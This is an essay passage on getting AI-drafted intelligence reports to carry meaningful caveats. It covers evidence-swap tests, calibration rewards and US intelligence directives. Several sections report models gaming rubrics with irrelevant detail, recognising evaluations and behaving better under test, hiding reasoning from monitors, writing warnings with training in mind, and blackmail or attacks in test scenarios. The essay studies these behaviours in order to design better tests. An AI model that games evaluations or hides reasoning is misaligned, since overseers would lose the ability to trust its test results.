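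The rule did not stop boilerplate from spreading. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that US annual reports became longer, more repetitive, less specific and fuller of boilerplate between 1996 and 2013, though boilerplate might have grown even more without the rule. Companies have a reason to mention every conceivable risk because they don't have to estimate how likely each one is. ICD 203 gives analysts less room to do this because they must explain how an uncertainty affects a judgement.

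The comparison is limited because a court decides whether a company deserves protection from a lawsuit, usually after investors have lost money, while an official needs to know beforehand how much to rely on a forecast. A warning that names the right risk could satisfy a court without helping the official estimate the size of that risk.

### Passing with irrelevant detail

Once a developer rewards a model for a low boilerplate share and plenty of names and figures, the model may learn to produce them whether or not they matter. It could write:

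> The informant reported the order on 14 March from a town 40 kilometres south of the base, in a message of 212 words.

The sentence would score well on both measures because it is full of specifics and unlikely to share a phrase with any other report, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe the informant.

In the experiments in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, specific names and quantities made investors more willing to invest when the text was about the causes of a risk, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A model could therefore pass a careless deletion test by adding irrelevant detail, since removing it might change readers' estimates.

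A careless evidence swap would be no better, because if two source files contain different dates and distances, the caveats will differ too, and a scorer who only checks for differences will give credit. The evaluator should change a relevant fact and an irrelevant one in separate runs. The estimate should change when the informant's record changes, but not when only the length of the message changes. A rater who deducts points for faults, as van Gelder proposed, could also deduct for any detail the report never connects to a judgement.

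A model trained directly on swap tests might learn to lower every estimate by ten points whenever a source looks weak. It would pass ordinary cases but fail those where the weak source is irrelevant or another source has already confirmed the claim. Evaluators need a steady supply of such cases and need to keep them out of the training data.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might write careful caveats during a test and boilerplate the rest of the time. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly used software designed to recognise emissions tests and lower exhaust emissions during them. A language model may learn to recognise tests without being designed to.

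In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concluded that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

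A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activations, it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the US level within a few months.

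A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may affect its results more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in ordinary use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

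In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a single sentence to tell Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The sentence hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result may fit with what Hsu and Arnesen found. The result is tentative, since peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the sentence because it had looked most revealing in earlier tests.

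A prompt such as "assess the reliability of the sources" could spoil an agency's evidence-swap test by revealing its purpose. The agency would do better to take files from ordinary work, change one source, and send them through the usual system with the usual request. It could also compare the caveats in its test reports with those in its everyday products. If the test reports are much more specific about similar sources, the test has measured what the model can do when the task looks like an evaluation.

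Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion will help less than it used to. AISI found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where a model needs long reasoning to misbehave, but writing a boilerplate caveat takes hardly any reasoning.

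OpenAI describes an internal model that, during reinforcement learning, sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. OpenAI's examples include adding warnings or disclosures with training in mind, and considering how training might favour one forecast over another. A warning written for that reason could be accurate and useful, but an evaluator who found it in a training run couldn't assume that the model would also write one for an official.

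A bad test result still counts when the model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test. In re-creations of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. An agency could treat caveats the same way, because if a model writes boilerplate when it suspects that someone is checking, there is little reason to expect better from it in ordinary use.

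## Can specifications and training produce the substance?

An agency whose system fails an evidence-swap test can change the system's instructions, training or design. New instructions are the easiest to try. But the obvious instruction, "include caveats about sources and uncertainty", is also the most likely to produce boilerplate, because a model can satisfy it with the same paragraph in every report.

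### A caveat only where it changes something

A conditional rule would be better. The model would state a caveat only if it could name the weakness, the judgement affected and the size of the effect, and would otherwise leave it out. Written this way, standard 2 of ICD 203, on uncertainty, might read:

> If a judgement depends on a source with a known weakness, or on an assumption that could be wrong, estimate the probability again without it. If the estimate changes by five percentage points or more, state the weakness, the judgement and the new estimate. Otherwise, omit the caveat.

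The two instructions give different results in the missile brigade example. The figures below start from even odds that the brigade will deploy, and the intercepted message is eight times as likely to turn up if it will deploy as if it won't.

| Evidence | Estimate with the informant | Estimate without | "Include caveats" | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak informant only | 60% | 50% | Caveat | Caveat, with both estimates |
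| Weak informant and intercepted message | 92% | 89% | Caveat | No caveat |
| Strong informant only | 86% | 50% | Caveat | No caveat |

ICD 206 already works somewhat like this, since analysts must describe a source's quality only where it matters to a judgement. The official would still learn from a source summary that the 86 per cent is based on one person.

The rule needs some repairs before anyone could use it. A model's estimates vary from run to run, so the threshold has to be larger than that variation. Four weak reports might each move the estimate by three points and together move it by twelve, so the model has to test them together as well as individually. Some doubts are also hard to quantify. An analyst may suspect that a foreign service is feeding false information to every source and have no idea how much that should change the estimate. If the rule allows "effect unknown",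 that phrase could become the new boilerplate. If it doesn't, the model will either leave out a serious doubt or make up a figure. It seems better to allow the phrase and count how often the model uses it.

A model could appear to comply by omitting every caveat, because an official can't tell whether a report has no serious weakness or its writer never looked for one. It could also invent the second estimate, but rerunning the system without the source would expose that.

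Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a rule on intelligence reports. Its wording would probably need a lot of testing, judging by experience with model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Anthropic put more than 300,000 queries about conflicting values to models from four developers and found thousands of cases where a specification contradicted itself or was open to more than one interpretation. "Caveat any significant weakness" would have the same problem, which is a reason to put a number in the rule, even an arbitrary one.

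### A reward for stating the right probability

Instructions can only draw on abilities the model already has. If it can't distinguish a 60 per cent chance from a 90 per cent one, the conditional rule will produce precise but meaningless statements. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried to train that ability directly.

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a penalty:

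> reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The penalty is the squared error from the Brier score. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the average reward is:

> p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is a square, so it can only reduce the reward, and it vanishes when *q* equals *p*. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, stating 60 per cent gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 90 per cent gives 0.27 and stating complete certainty gives 0.20.

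A model that states its confidence honestly earns *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being correct earns an average of 0.36, while one with a 30 per cent chance earns only 0.09. Without the 1 for a correct answer, only the penalty would remain, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

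Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, another standard way to score forecasts, would bring that problem back. With natural logarithms, an answer honestly given with 50 per cent confidence would score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. The wrong answer would score higher until the honest one had about a 65 per cent chance of being correct.

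### What the calibration reward achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, and replaced the missing paragraphs with irrelevant text. The model therefore had to handle missing evidence, much as an analyst does.

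To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. An error of 0.37 means confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
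| Ordinary reward, told to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, told not to analyse | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The third row is the experiment's closest equivalent to an instruction to include caveats. The model wrote a passage about its uncertainty, but its calibration barely improved. The reward helped far more, even without such a passage, and the two together worked best. The model trained with the reward also gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent, or chance, after ordinary training.

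In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The researchers also tried showing the model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, before training. This reduced the error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

An agency should worry most about the last column of the table, which shows results on unfamiliar question sets. Even the best version was off by 21 points on average there, so answers it gave with 80 per cent confidence might have been right only about 60 per cent of the time. It also tended to give contradictory answers confidence levels that added up to more than 100 per cent, as if it gave deployment 65 per cent and an exercise 50 in the brigade example. Larger models may transfer the skill better, but Damani and colleagues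 tested only this small one.

The reward also depends only on the answer and the stated percentage, so a model could learn to say 60 per cent at the right times and still explain it with "our information is incomplete". The researchers also use "confidence" for what ICD 203 calls likelihood, so the reward doesn't teach a model when to write "moderate confidence".

### Forecasts without early answers

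HotpotQA includes the correct answer to each question, but an agency has to wait until next year to score a forecast about whether a coup will happen then, and it can never score some judgements.

Even when outcomes do become known, each one provides very little training signal. Suppose again that the true chance of deployment is 60 per cent. On average, a forecast of 60 scores only 0.01 higher than a forecast of 70. Chance hides that difference in any single case, because 70 scores 0.07 higher than 60 if the brigade deploys and 0.13 lower if it doesn't. It would take about 370 such forecasts to show reliably that 60 is the better number.

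An agency could train a model on questions that resolve within days and hope that the skill carries over to slower ones. The weak results on unfamiliar question sets suggest that it might not, since next week's troop movements and a regime's stability over five years differ in subject as well as timescale. The agency could also replace the outcome with an estimate from an expert or an LLM judge, which is available immediately. But the model would then learn to match those estimates, and the problem of models exploiting rubrics would return.

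### Teaching the reasons for a rule

A developer can also show a model examples of good caveats or explain why caveats matter. Published comparisons of these two approaches concern ethical behaviour, so they apply to analytic reports only by analogy. They are still very relevant to surface compliance.

Anthropic ran several such comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026. One test puts a model in an invented situation where it could resort to blackmail. Training on similar situations reduced bad behaviour in the test but not on a separate set of automated audits. The researchers called such training risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. According to Anthropic's text, which MarketNews reposted, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate near zero after training on such situations but misbehaved much more often than later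 models in situations unlike them.

Training examples worked better when they included the reasoning. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the blackmail rate fell from 22 to 15 per cent when the model trained on good responses alone, and to 3 per cent when the same responses included ethical deliberation. Training on conversations in which the model advised users on difficult ethical problems also worked, although they looked nothing like the test. About 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

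Explanations can also come before the examples. In a method called model spec midtraining, Anthropic first trains a model on many invented documents that explain what a specification requires and why, and then on examples of the behaviour. The thinking is that examples alone don't establish which principle the model should learn. Ten reports with caveats about informants could teach "add a caveat when there is an informant" as easily as "add a caveat when a weak source matters". According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models trained this way adhered significantly better to the intended values, even in situations absent from training.

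Developers have moved in this direction. In *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec and said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. These are statements of intent, so they are evidence of the companies' approach but not of its results.

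For analytic reports, the documents might explain that an official who learns that an informant lied needs to know how far to lower the estimate. That could help a model decide what to mention about a kind of source it has not encountered before. This might fail for two reasons. First, a capable model has probably already learned that blackmail is wrong, so training only has to make it act on that knowledge, whereas judging an informant may take skill that no explanation provides. Second, a model may learn to repeat the reasons without being guided by them. It might explain why source reliability matters and then ignore reliability in the estimate. Anthropic, summarising another study, *Believe It or Not*, reports that training on invented documents sometimes, but not always, gives a model genuine beliefs.

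Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on annotated reports and another on the same reports preceded by the explanations. They could then run evidence swaps on both, using regions and kinds of source that neither copy had seen in training.

### Estimates first, wording second

A different approach is to stop asking the model to write caveats freely. The system would first grade the sources and estimate the probability, store the values, and only then produce the sentence from them. For the missile brigade, the stored record might be:

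| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Informant's access | Second-hand | Original report |
| Informant's record | Last two reports on the brigade wrong | Informant's file |
| Estimate of deployment | 60% | Average of ten runs |
| Estimate without the informant | 50% | Ten runs with the report removed |
| Effect of the weakness | 10 points | Difference between the two |

Ordinary software could use the ICD 203 table to turn 60 per cent into "likely", and print the caveat because 10 points exceeds the threshold. The sentence may look like a template because its wording would be fixed, but its content would depend on the case.

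The design works only if the estimates come from separate runs. If the model fills in all five fields of the form in one run, the result can be boilerplate with more structure, because the model can settle on 60 per cent for one estimate, make up 50 per cent for the other, and grade every source B2.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes recording judgements about sources and their weight as structured data when analysts make them. Nobody may revise an entry afterwards, so the team can use the Brier score to grade what the analyst thought at the time, and can trace a wrong forecast to the source or weighting that caused it. The writers, practitioners who are building such a system, acknowledge that they have yet to demonstrate the approach over a long track record.

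They also leave the judgements to people, because a model's account of its reasoning does not reliably show why it reached a conclusion. That is a serious objection to letting a model fill in the record. The reruns partly address it, since they measure how the estimate changes without the informant's report and don't depend on the model's own explanation. The grade for the informant's access has no such check, so a person should compare it with the file.

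### Separate reviewers and a log

An agency could have a second model look for weaknesses in the same source files before it sees the draft. Suppose the writer and the reviewer each miss 20 per cent of the weak sources. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12 per cent, and if the two models share all their blind spots, the reviewer will catch nothing the writer missed. Models from one developer often make their largest forecasting errors on the same questions, so the reviewer should be a model from another developer or a person.

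Damani and colleagues tested something close to a separate reviewer by training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other question sets, slightly worse than the 0.03 and 0.21 of the model that had learned to judge its own answers. The reviewer helped a great deal on familiar questions but, like the self-judging model, was poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

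Review can become a formality too. A reviewer that reads the draft first may adopt its conclusion, and one rewarded for finding faults may produce a stock list of them. The agency can measure this by planting a weak source in some files, then counting how often the reviewer finds it and how often it objects to files with no planted fault.

A log would link each caveat to the passage in the source file that justifies it and to the runs that show its effect. An auditor could then check these links for ten caveats a week. But a log that only records which documents the system opened would not show whether the evidence in them affected the judgement.

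### What US policy requires

Until recently, many analysts couldn't use generative AI for this work. SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) described managers who banned it or restricted it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. Policy now encourages its use, with conditions. ICD 505, which the Director of National Intelligence signed on 17 January 2025, aims to speed up adoption, and Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that a further framework and standards were coming.

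As well as holding staff accountable for analysis they derive from AI, ODNI sets several requirements in ICD 505 that bear on caveats:

- Staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace a system's findings.
- Agencies must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as is practicable.
- They must test their systems for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose.
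- They must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public chatbots that an agency hasn't modified and that staff use lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. But the finished product still has to meet ICD 203 and ICD 206, however the analyst researched it.

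Traceability and testing could support the log and the evidence swaps described above, although ODNI does not require either by name. The notice to recipients is more likely to become boilerplate, because it is informative only while some products don't carry it. The CIA plans to build classified generative AI into every analytic platform within two years, to draft judgements and "edit for tradecraft", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026). Once AI has influenced nearly every product, nearly every product will carry the notice, and officials will learn nothing from it. A notice that named the task, such as "AI estimated the probability; an analyst graded the sources", would stay useful for longer.

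Two essays in the CIA's journal in September 2026 look beyond such rules to how agencies organise analysis. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision makers can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch its missiles, so they delegate the observing and interpreting to an intelligence service. If the analyst then delegates part of the interpreting to a model, a caveat has to pass from the model to the analyst and then to the official without being lost. The analyst has to check it against the informant's file, because the official can't open that file.

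In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA senior analyst Schlickenmaier describes six forms of such intelligence, proposes investments and policy changes to bring it about, and warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete before they know it. Agencies that rebuild analysis around software will have to decide which steps the software enforces. They could use it to make analysts record an estimate before drafting starts, or to check that every heading has text under it, which is easier to build.

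### Cheaper tests and cheaper imitations

Brian Lessenberry, a former chief AI officer at the State Department's intelligence bureau, is optimistic that AI can help analysts consider alternatives. In the May 2026 Cipher Brief article that warned of "performative" tradecraft, he argued that weighing competing hypotheses used to take a lot of time and labour, and that AI tools can now do it at scale. He wants the standards built into the tools, along with records of the prompts analysts used and why they chose a model.

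The brigade example supports his point about effort. A thorough test of a judgement with four sources needs one set of runs with all four included, four sets with one source removed and six with two removed. At ten runs per set, that comes to 110 analyses. No office could ask its analysts to do that many, but it could have a model do them.

Edmondson gives a reason to expect agencies to use the technology differently. If platforms select for speed and legibility, as Edmondson argues, analysts under pressure will choose the tool that gets a draft through review soonest. One run that writes a convincing alternatives section still costs far less than 110 runs that test the alternatives, even though AI has made both cheaper, and the reader may see the same paragraph either way.

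The effect of features such as the CIA's planned editing for tradecraft will depend largely on how agencies build them. If a draft doesn't explain why an exercise is less likely than a deployment, a tool that flags the gap makes the analyst think about it, while one that writes the explanation removes the only visible sign that nobody had. The tool could safely correct a probability word that doesn't match the recorded estimate, but it should prompt the analyst to supply any missing reason.

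When tests are easy to repeat, analysts may also be tempted to cite results selectively. Estimates will vary across 110 runs, and an analyst who can choose among them will find some support for almost any headline. The log therefore has to include every run, even those that contradict the headline, and the report should give the range of estimates.
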